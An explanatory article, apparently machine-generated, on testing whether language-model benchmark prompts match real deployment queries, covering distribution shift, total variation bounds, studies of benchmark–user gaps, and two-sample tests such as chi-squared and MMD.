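# Testing whether benchmark prompts match the queries an AI model meets in deployment

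## What does it mean for a benchmark to match a deployment?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the model's responses, often as pass or fail. A prompt is the text that a user or a test sends to the model. Developers publish the average score, and many readers treat it as a forecast of how the model will behave in deployment, where it answers real users. Each deployment has its own traffic, tools and system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text). The forecast is good only if the benchmark's prompts, and the model's responses to them, resemble those in the deployment.

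As an example of what can go wrong, suppose every prompt falls into one of five categories, and within each category the prompts and the model's responses are alike in the benchmark and in deployment.

| Category | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 15% | 90% |
| Writing | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Factual questions | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Advice | 8% | 23% | 50% |
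| Harmful requests | 2% | 2% | 60% |

The benchmark average weights each pass rate by the category's share of the benchmark: 0.40 × 90 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 60 = 78.2%. Weighting the same pass rates by the deployment shares gives 71.2%. The average is lower because users send the model less code, which it handles well, and ask it for more advice, which it handles badly.

### What an average assumes

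An evaluator who averages scores over a benchmark gives every prompt the same weight. The average describes how the model did on those prompts, but using it to draw conclusions about other prompts makes the equal weighting an assumption. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that the plain average suits a benchmark whose prompts are a random sample from some real-world distribution of interest. They hold that benchmark prompts generally aren't such a sample, and that the distribution of interest depends on the use. When they reweighted the prompts of four well-known benchmarks in several ways, scores changed by as much as 10% and models moved by as many as five places in the rankings.

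*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states the assumption explicitly, treating the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". The benchmark average then estimates the mean score over that super-population. Its standard error (roughly, how much the average would vary from one random set of questions to the next) is √(Var(s)/n), where s is the score on one question and n is the number of questions. For pass-or-fail scores with average s̄, this becomes √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). If the benchmark in the example has 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 75.6% to 80.8%.

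The deployment average of 71.2% lies well outside that interval, even though the formula is correct. The interval covers only the chance variation from drawing another thousand prompts from the same source, and the deployment is a different source. The default error bars in lm-eval, a software library for running benchmarks, rest on the same assumption. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), they treat the questions as samples from "some distribution of interesting questions in the world". The error bars don't specify which distribution that is.

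### Prompts, responses and the joint distribution

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The prompt distribution, p(x), says how probable each possible prompt is in a given setting (for open-ended use, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, doubt that evidence can justify any particular one). Responses have a distribution too, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, and the same prompt sent twice can bring two different answers. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) accordingly treats each response as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the query. In symbols this is p(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution, which says how probable each pair of prompt and response is:

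p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

In the example, 8% of benchmark prompts ask for advice and the model passes half of them, so 4% of the benchmark's prompt–response pairs are advice requests with a passing response.

Any joint distribution splits this way, so two settings can differ in either factor. A difference in p(x) is a prompt shift, while a difference in p(y|x) is a response shift, meaning that the model responds differently to the same visible prompt. The five-category example has a prompt shift but no response shift.

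A model can show a response shift even when its weights stay the same, because x stands only for the visible prompt. The response also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model, including the system prompt, tools, sampling settings and filters. If the harness changes, p(y|x) can change with it. *Augur* (2026), a paper on a system for rehearsing product and policy decisions, tested three models on the same 11 cases, with the same scoring code, inside two different surrounding prompts. With the deployed application's prompt, the models got six to eight of the 11 cases right (54.5% to 72.7%). With a generic instruction prompt, they named actions outside the five that the task allowed, and accuracy fell sharply. Eleven cases are few, and much of the failure was in format rather than judgment. Still, an evaluator who compared only the cases would have found no difference between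 the two setups.

Both kinds of shift can occur at once. If the deployment's system prompt also lowered the pass rate on advice from 50% to 40%, the deployment average in the example would drop by another 2.3 points, to 68.9%.

### The hypothesis of a match

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, write P_B for the joint distribution of the benchmark and P_D for that of the deployment. A match is then the hypothesis

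H₀: P_B = P_D

Statisticians call a hypothesis of no difference a null hypothesis. Here, the null hypothesis is true only if there is neither a prompt shift nor a response shift. An evaluator sees only a sample from the deployment's distribution, and even two samples from the same distribution will differ by chance. A two-sample test is a procedure for checking whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain.

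Suppose an evaluator tests a single feature by drawing 20 prompts at random from the deployment and counting those about coding. Under the null hypothesis that coding has the same 40% share as in the benchmark, the count would be about eight. Say it is three. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from what the null hypothesis predicts, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test are true. Counting only shortfalls, it is the chance of three or fewer coding prompts out of 20 at a share of 40%, which is 0.016. The evaluator sets a cut-off before looking at the data, conventionally 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. With 20 prompts, that means rejecting it if three or fewer are about coding.

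When the null hypothesis is true, this rule still rejects it 1.6% of the time, an error called a false rejection. The test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. With the deployment's true coding share at 15%, the power is about 65%, so the evaluator would miss a difference of 25 percentage points in roughly one attempt out of three.

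If the count had been five, the p-value would be 0.13 and the evaluator would not reject the null hypothesis, but it would be a mistake to announce a match. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the test's assumptions, and they would not be unusual under many other hypotheses either. A small p-value signals that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. It may be the null hypothesis or, for instance, the assumption that the sample was random.

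H₀ is also limited, even when true, because it covers only prompts and responses, not what happens afterwards. Raman and colleagues call passing a test of H₀ "necessary but not sufficient". They separate "task" assumptions, which an evaluator can test on conversation data, from "outcome" assumptions, which need data on what people do next, such as whether a patient follows the advice. They reanalysed a trial of language models as medical assistants. The models identified the right condition 95% of the time when they worked alone from complete descriptions, but the figure was 34% when members of the public used them. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 of the 61 percentage points lost to task assumptions and 30 to outcome assumptions, though they warn that numbers from one case may not generalise.

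### A benchmark is a list, not a draw

The test with 20 prompts treated the benchmark's 40% as exact and only the deployment's share as uncertain. Whether this is right depends on what we take the benchmark to be.

Few benchmarks are random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It describes a benchmark's items as "effectively a sample" from a much larger set of possible items, yet only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and only 7.0% used it exclusively. More often, developers chose items to cover a task or meet some criterion, and 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily available datasets. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which concerns image generators, is an exception. It draws 1,000 test prompts uniformly at random from a pool of real ones, so the average over the test set is an unbiased estimate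 of the average over the pool. However, the pool had already been filtered, and the guarantee does not cover the prompts that the filter removed.

An evaluator can ask whether a hand-picked list of prompts could pass as a sample from the deployment. The null hypothesis is then that the list looks like a random draw of the same size from deployment traffic. Under this reading, the benchmark's shares carry sampling error, as the deployment's do. For example, a share of 40% among 1,000 random prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Although somebody chose the prompts, treating them as a random draw is useful because the p-value then measures how often a real random draw would look at least as unusual as this list. A list doesn't have to be random to pass. If a designer filled quotas to copy the deployment's mix of prompts, the list might well pass, and its average could be a good forecast.

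Alternatively, the evaluator can treat the list as a population of its own, so that its shares are known exactly and only the deployment's shares need estimating. This is a different hypothesis and calls for a different test. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021), a theoretical computer science paper, uses "identity testing" for the case where one distribution is known in advance and "equivalence testing" for the case where both are unknown and the tester has samples from each. Equivalence testing in this sense needs at least as many samples as identity testing. Statisticians use "equivalence test" differently, for a test in which rejecting the null hypothesis supports the claim that two distributions differ by less than a stated margin.

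Without collecting any data, an evaluator can reject the literal hypothesis that the benchmark's list of prompts is a population identical to the deployment. A population of 1,000 fixed strings gives no probability to any other prompt, and real users will hardly ever type those exact strings. The hypothesis is worth testing only when the evaluator compares a summary of the prompts, such as their category, length or embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together). A match then means only that the benchmark and the deployment are alike in that summary.

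Which version to choose depends on the claim. If the claim is that this benchmark's published score carries over to a deployment, it makes sense to treat the list of prompts as fixed, because everyone who runs the benchmark runs the same list. If the claim is that the process that produced the benchmark yields deployment-like prompts, the list is better treated as a sample. This second claim matters, for example, when the benchmark's authors plan to write more prompts.

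*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction for scores. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions, and that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither quantity is accuracy in deployment, because "similar" means similar to the benchmark. In the five-category example, a larger universe of questions with the benchmark's mix would still give 78.2%, and the deployment would still give 71.2%.

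### Total variation distance and the gap in scores

A test of H₀ assesses whether two distributions differ, but an evaluator will usually care more about how much they differ. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives equivalent formulas for it, and the most convenient is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. For the five categories, that is (0.25 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.15 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. One event with this difference is "the prompt is about coding", which has probability 0.40 in the benchmark and 0.15 in the deployment.

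The example assumes that the settings are alike within each category, so 0.25 is also the distance between the joint distributions. In real data, this distance could be larger than the distance between category shares, but never smaller. It could be larger if, for example, the deployment's coding questions were harder than the benchmark's.

The distance matters because it limits how far a score can be off. For any score s between 0 and 1, the mean under the deployment and the mean under the benchmark differ by at most the total variation distance (TV):

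|E_D[s] − E_B[s]| ≤ TV(P_B, P_D)

We can prove this by writing the difference in means as the sum, over all pairs of prompt and response, of s(x, y) × [p_D(x, y) − p_B(x, y)]. The brackets add up to the total variation distance over the pairs that are more probable in the deployment, and to minus that distance over the other pairs, because each distribution sums to 1 and so the brackets sum to 0 overall. Since s is between 0 and 1, the difference in means is largest when s is 1 on the pairs more probable in the deployment and 0 on the others, and it then equals the distance. Reversing those scores gives the minimum, which is minus the distance. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, contains a full version of the argument, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states the bound for joint distributions.

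In the example, the bound allows a gap of 25 points, but the actual gap is 7. The bound is loose because the pass rates range only from 50% to 90%. A quarter of the prompts change category, and each change can shift the pass rate by at most 40 points, so the gap can't exceed 10 points. Moving 10% of all prompts from coding to writing lowers their pass rate by 10 points, and moving 15% from coding to advice lowers theirs by 40 points, which gives a gap of 0.10 × 10 + 0.15 × 40 = 7 points.

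For rare events the bound is much less helpful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with no harmful outputs on 520 prompts has, with 95% confidence, a harm rate below 0.57% on prompts drawn the same way as the benchmark's. At a total variation distance of 0.25, the limit for the deployment rises by 25 percentage points to 25.57%, which is of little use. Kaur also shows that without an assumption linking the two distributions, a clean result sets no upper limit on harm in deployment, since all the harm could come from prompts that the benchmark almost never includes. Kaur measured a clear separation between two safety benchmarks and ordinary chatbot queries, which is a reason not to make that assumption without evidence.

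## How far are existing benchmarks from real queries?

Measuring the gap between a benchmark and real use requires a collection of real queries, and researchers repeatedly use two public ones. WildChat holds a million queries from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers use their data. LMSYS-Chat-1M is another large log of chatbot conversations.

Neither log can represent every deployment. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) groups English prompts from WildChat by time, user group and place, and compares the groups with MAUVE, a score computed from embeddings that is near 1 when two sets of texts overlap and near 0 when they don't. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods, but only 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo.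 Real queries therefore come from many distributions, and any measured gap compares a benchmark with one sample from one of them.

### Topic

AdvBench and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests that testers send to a model to see whether it refuses. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, measuring similarity both by words, with more weight on rarer ones (TF-IDF), and by neural embedding. The average similarity between prompts within the benchmarks was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embedding. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was less than a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055.

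Those averages would be weak evidence on their own, because a varied collection of queries has a low average similarity to almost anything, including itself. Kaur also found that the benchmarks differed from the real queries on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which accounts for how similar the real queries are to one another, and on a second distance measure. However, on these measures AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so the two benchmarks evidently sample different harmful requests despite having the same purpose.

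Kaur cautions that the LMSYS queries represent ordinary use. Deployed models also receive deliberate attacks, and a safety benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to those attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to test this, so the measurement does not include the comparison that matters most for catastrophic misuse.

A topic gap is more of a problem in a benchmark meant to cover ordinary questions. Liu, Xie and Jiang (*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, 2026) used a language model to label about 6,000 real queries about climate change and about 3,000 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark of climate knowledge, by topic. The share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark, which had almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition. Because the share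 of this one topic differs by about 63 points, the total variation distance between the two sets' topic distributions is at least about 0.63.

The questions also differed in purpose. About 60% of benchmark questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real queries, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. This difference remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions on atmospheric science, so the mix of topics doesn't explain it. The real queries came from three separate services with nearly the same topic profiles (cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions), so the gap is unlikely to be specific to one service. This similarity is compatible with the large differences within WildChat, because comparing 25 broad topics within a single subject is much coarser than comparing embeddings of whole prompts.

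Other studies compare benchmarks with data on doctor visits or occupations instead of chatbot traffic. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, profiled 18,707 queries from six consumer health benchmarks. Of these, 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions account for 39% of visits to doctors' offices. People may well take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor, so 39% is only a rough guide to what the share should be. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations and shows a heavy tilt towards programming. Occupations are an even rougher guide, because programmers may use AI agents more than other workers do, in which case real agent traffic is also tilted towards programming.

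*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) uses surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of language models, including summarising and reviewing work. It finds well-matched benchmarks for four of them.

Even where the topic label matches, coverage within the topic can be uneven. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool over 70,000 benchmark items. In a search for items on writing a function, a language model judged 86.7% of the results relevant for Python but 10.0% for the programming language Go. An evaluator who checked only the share of "coding" prompts would miss this difference.

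### Style

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of style for coding. It examines SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which give an AI agent a software project and a written problem, then check its solution with automated tests. The problems come from GitHub issues, where people publicly report bugs or request features.

Kim and colleagues took real requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a log of coding sessions from open-source developers who opted in by installing a recording tool. The log excludes developers who work on private code or prefer not to share their sessions. Kim and colleagues kept the first request of each session and removed those that didn't ask for software work, which left 718.

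A language model then labelled the style of every text. It classed 86.8% of the real requests as casual, but 84.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and all of those in SWE-bench Pro as formal. About half of the real requests (51.3%) were commands, while about 89% of the benchmark problems were plain statements. Real requests and benchmark problems did not differ consistently in how certain the writer sounded or in grammatical perspective.

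### Length and missing information

Real coding requests were also shorter, averaging 1,427 characters against 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks. The difference in content was much larger. Of the real requests, 88% gave only the problem, or the problem with incidental extras such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The other benchmark problems typically added steps for reproducing the bug, details of the user's software, or what the program should do instead.

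Benchmark questions written by a language model can be even wordier compared with what people type. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a system that answers students' questions at a Polish university using relevant pages retrieved from the faculty's documents. They had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from those documents and collected 322 authentic ones by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the authentic ones 6.8. A randomly chosen synthetic question would be longer than a randomly chosen authentic one more than nine times out of ten.

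The students also asked about different things. Class schedules made up 27.0% of their questions but 8.3% of the synthetic ones, and the academic calendar made up 7.5% of their questions but none of the synthetic ones. No single page in the collection could answer 49% of the students' questions, often because they needed live or personal information. A question generated from a document always has such a page, so the synthetic set couldn't be used to test whether the system handles unanswerable questions sensibly. The students were filling in a survey, though, which may have made them briefer than they would be with a chatbot.

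### User behaviour

Many conversations go beyond one prompt. To test a model over several turns, developers often use a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users on coding and writing tasks.

They took 5,000 real conversations for each task, extracted the user's goal from each, and had every simulator pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, covering matters such as how the user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. Mehri and colleagues converted the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. That gave two lists of proportions, P for real users and Q for simulated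 ones, which they compared by the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log[Q(c)/M(c)]

Here c runs over the clusters and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 when the proportions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The baseline divergence, measured between real conversations and others in which different real users had similar goals, was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246, almost nine times the baseline. For writing, the lowest divergence was 0.411, from a model whose training data overlapped with the test conversations, and the next lowest was 0.466. A simple classifier using the embeddings could tell real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator, compared with 50% for guessing. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom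 reproduced the terse, commanding tone of some real users, and it thanked and greeted too often.

The size of this gap depends heavily on how the conversations are represented. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations, or only the user's messages, every simulator looked close to real users. They attribute this to shared vocabulary and subject matter, which is plausible because the simulators were given the real users' goals. To validate the behaviour descriptions, they showed people three descriptions at a time, two from one cluster and one from another, and people picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time. An evaluator who compared only text embeddings could conclude that simulated and real users match when they behave very differently.

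Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found similar differences on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests to an airline or a shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in place of the simulator. Of the people's turns, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% when GPT-4o played the customer. Simulators also tended to give all the details at the start, so the agent did not have to ask for them.

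### Effects on scores

A large difference between a benchmark and real queries can make the benchmark's score very inaccurate, but doesn't prove that it is. Kaur, Liu and colleagues, Rajkomar and colleagues, and Mehri and colleagues measured what benchmarks or simulated conversations contain, but not how much the mismatch changes a model's results. The studies of coding requests, university questions and τ-bench did measure that change.

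Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark problems to be as sparse and casual as typical real requests, without changing the underlying tasks. All seven models they tested solved fewer problems, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second.

With four of the models, they then varied style and information separately. Rewriting the full problems in a casual style made no difference on average for bug fixes and lowered the success rate by 1.8 points for feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. Leaving out the description of the program's expected behavior lowered the success rate on bug fixes by 8.0 points, and the drop was significant for all four models. Missing information therefore affected the scores much more than formality did. The seven models did not include the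 strongest available, and the agents could not ask the user questions, which might have recovered some of the loss.

For the university system, Kucia and Gawlik measured how often the first five pages retrieved included the right one. A hybrid of keyword and embedding search did best on the synthetic questions, succeeding on 89.6% of them, but it succeeded on only 52.7% of the authentic questions that had a right page. The drop remained significant after they controlled for question category, so a different mix of categories can't explain all of it.

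They also report that the choice of retriever reverses. Embedding search alone scored 0.849 on synthetic questions, behind the hybrid, but 0.545 on authentic ones, ahead of the hybrid's 0.527. With 165 authentic questions, that gap is 90 successes against 87, so it is safer to say that the hybrid's advantage disappeared. This still matters because the hybrid was slower. The authentic score also reflects more than retrieval quality. The students' questions were so concentrated on a few pages that always returning the five most requested ones would also have scored 0.545.

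User behaviour affects scores too. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human customers and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates than the human customers did. Four models trained to imitate people produced lower rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions. The human customers were paid participants playing a role, so they may have behaved differently from people who actually needed to change a flight.

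*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed. With participants in the US, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of the gap on the always-failed tasks is a selection effect, because the agent may have failed all five runs of a task by chance.

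Averaged over the six levels, the agent's simulated success rate was 50% by construction, and its success rate with US participants was 45.2%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, which is close to the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, almost 11 points below the simulated rate.

### Distances and formal tests

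Most of these gaps are distances or differences in shares, with no test of whether chance could explain them. Kaur gives MMD values but no p-values, and Liu and colleagues give cosine similarities. Mehri and colleagues also compare real users with other real users, which provides a baseline for interpreting the distances. Some of that baseline is probably sampling noise, since 5,000 conversations in 500 clusters average only ten per cluster.

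Kucia and Gawlik made a similar check and found a JS divergence of 0.203 bits between the categories of their synthetic and authentic questions. When they repeatedly drew 165 synthetic questions at random and compared them with the full synthetic set, the divergence was about 0.016 bits, so sample size can explain little of the gap. Their 0.203 isn't comparable with Mehri and colleagues' figures, because JS divergence depends on how finely one divides the data. They also tested for a difference in question length and got a p-value below 0.001. The test treats the 322 authentic questions as independent, but only 89 students wrote them, so it overstates the evidence.

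A formal test adds little when the gap is this large. Casual writing appears in 86.8% of real coding requests but at most 15.2% of SWE-bench Verified prompts, and each share has a standard error below two points. An evaluator needs a test when the gap is smaller or when only a few deployment queries are available.

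## Which tests can compare two sets of prompts?

Standard two-sample tests work on counts or numbers, so an evaluator first has to convert each prompt to a simpler form, such as a category, a length or an embedding. The form largely determines which test to use. The tests below all treat the prompts in each set as independent draws, so they overstate the evidence for a difference when one user contributes several prompts.

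### Category counts

When every prompt has a category label, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, include it in a comparison of methods for detecting that a model's inputs have changed. The statistic is

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where the sum runs over every category in each of the two sets. O is the actual number of prompts in that category and set. E is the number to expect if both sets had the same shares, which is the size of the set times the category's share in the two sets combined. Under the null hypothesis, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of categories.

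Suppose the evaluator draws 500 prompts from each setting in the five-category example, and the sample shares equal the true ones. The benchmark sample has 200 coding prompts and the deployment sample has 75. If both settings had the same share of coding prompts, the expected count would be 137.5 in each sample, so coding adds 2 × 62.5² / 137.5 = 56.8 to the chi-squared statistic. Advice adds 36.3 and writing adds 10.0. Factual questions and harmful requests add nothing because their shares are the same in both samples. The total is about 103, far above the 5% cut-off of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom.

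With 30 prompts in each set and the same shares, the statistic is only about 6.2 and the evaluator can't reject the null hypothesis, even though the two settings differ as much as before. At this sample size, the test's power against that difference is about 48%, so it would miss the difference roughly half the time.

This version of the test treats both sets as random samples. If the benchmark is a fixed list with known shares, the evaluator should use the goodness-of-fit version, which sums over the deployment's counts only and calculates E from the benchmark's shares. The 30 deployment prompts then give a statistic of 14.6, which is above the cut-off, because the benchmark no longer adds sampling error. However, the chi-squared approximation is poor when expected counts are small. A common rule of thumb asks for at least five, and here the expected count is 2.4 for advice and 0.6 for harmful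 requests. The evaluator can get a safer p-value by simulation, drawing 30 labels at the benchmark's shares many thousands of times and counting how often the statistic is at least 14.6.

A chi-squared test can't detect differences within a category, such as a different balance of Python and Go among the coding prompts. The test also depends on consistent labelling. If a person labels the benchmark prompts and a language model labels the deployment prompts, a difference in how they label will look like a difference between the prompts.

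### Single features

Some properties of a prompt are numbers, such as its length or the proportion of words that are misspelled. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers by their cumulative shares. If F_B(z) is the share of benchmark prompts with length at most z, and F_D(z) is the same share for the deployment, the statistic is the largest gap between them at any length:

Z = max over z of |F_B(z) − F_D(z)|

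With 500 prompts a side, the 5% cut-off is about 0.086, so a difference of nine percentage points in the share of prompts with at most 100 characters would be enough to reject the null hypothesis. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Having at most 100 characters is one such event, so the true gap at any length is a lower limit on that distance.

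The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, another common choice, checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other. It can detect that a benchmark's prompts are generally longer than real ones, but it can miss a difference in spread. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, ran several tests on samples from a normal distribution and from a heavier-tailed one with the same mean and variance. Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney did worst, because neither sample tended to have higher values. The test could likewise miss the difference between a benchmark of medium-length prompts and a deployment where prompts are either very short or very long.

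Testing more features makes at least one false rejection more likely. With 20 independent features and a cut-off of 0.05 for each, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.0025. In the example with 500 prompts a side, the gap needed for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov rejection rises from 0.086 to about 0.116. The correction is valid however the features depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap, as length in words and length in characters do.

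Tests on single features also miss differences in how features combine. Suppose half the prompts in each set are about coding and half are long, but all the long prompts in deployment are about coding and none in the benchmark are. Separate tests of topic and length would find no difference.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares whole embeddings at once. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it by taking a class of smooth functions and finding the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. For suitable classes there is no need to search, because a formula gives the answer in terms of a kernel, a function k(u, v) that measures how similar two embeddings are. With embeddings u₁, …, u_m from the benchmark and v₁, …, v_n from the deployment, the usual estimate is

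MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(vᵢ, vⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(uᵢ, vⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a prompt with itself. In words, this is the average similarity within the benchmark, plus the average similarity within the deployment, minus twice the average similarity between them. The estimate can come out slightly negative when the two distributions are the same. The formula also works for pairs of prompt and response, given a kernel that compares pairs.

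In the five-category example, let the similarity be 1 if two prompts share a category and 0 otherwise. Two random benchmark prompts share a category with probability 0.2968, two deployment prompts with probability 0.2558, and one of each with probability 0.2288. MMD² is then 0.2968 + 0.2558 − 2 × 0.2288 = 0.095. Gretton and colleagues show that, with this kernel, MMD² equals the sum of the squared differences between the two sets' category shares, which here is 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.095.

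Chi-squared also uses squared differences but divides each by the expected count, which gives rare categories more weight. A rise in harmful requests from 1% to 3% adds as much to this MMD² as a rise in coding requests from 40% to 42%, but it adds about 20 times as much to chi-squared as the coding rise does. Chi-squared is therefore the better choice for comparing categories when the rare ones matter.

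**Choosing the kernel.** The most common kernel for embeddings is the Gaussian, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two embeddings and σ is the bandwidth. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, 2025) explains that the MMD between two distributions under this kernel is zero only if they are identical. Simpler kernels lack this property. With cosine similarity, for example, MMD compares only the average embeddings (after scaling each to length 1), so it can't distinguish a benchmark of similar prompts from varied deployment queries with the same average.

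The bandwidth sets how close two prompts must be to count as similar. If it is tiny, each prompt resembles only itself, and if it is huge, all prompts look alike. Many evaluators set it to the median distance between all pairs of prompts (the median heuristic). *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tried six bandwidths in a related test. The median was broadly as good as the best fixed value, while the smallest and largest bandwidths had noticeably lower power. False rejections stayed near 5% throughout, so a bad bandwidth makes the test less likely to find a real difference but not more likely to report a false one.

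The evidence on large bandwidths is mixed. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites earlier work in which any bandwidth above the median gave the same power. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on one kernel can combine several in a single statistic, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) proposes, but can't legitimately try many kernels on the same data and keep the one with the smallest p-value.

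**The permutation procedure.** No simple table gives the cut-off for MMD, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the prompts. Evaluators usually find the p-value by shuffling the labels:

1. Pool the m benchmark prompts and n deployment prompts, compute the similarity of every pair, and calculate MMD² with the true labels.
2. Pick m prompts at random from the pool, call them "benchmark" and the rest "deployment", and recalculate MMD² from the same similarities.
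3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 999.
4. Count the shuffles in which MMD² was at least as large as with the true labels, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

Shuffling works because, if all the prompts come from one distribution, every assignment of the labels is equally likely. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes that shuffling controls the false rejection rate at any sample size. The procedure also works for other statistics, including chi-squared when counts are small. If some users contributed several prompts, the evaluator should keep each user's prompts together in the shuffle.

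An MMD value is hard to interpret without a p-value. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values from different kernels aren't comparable, and it compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests instead. So the MMD values of 0.014 to 0.020 that Kaur found between safety benchmarks and real queries can't be compared with those from a study that used another kernel.

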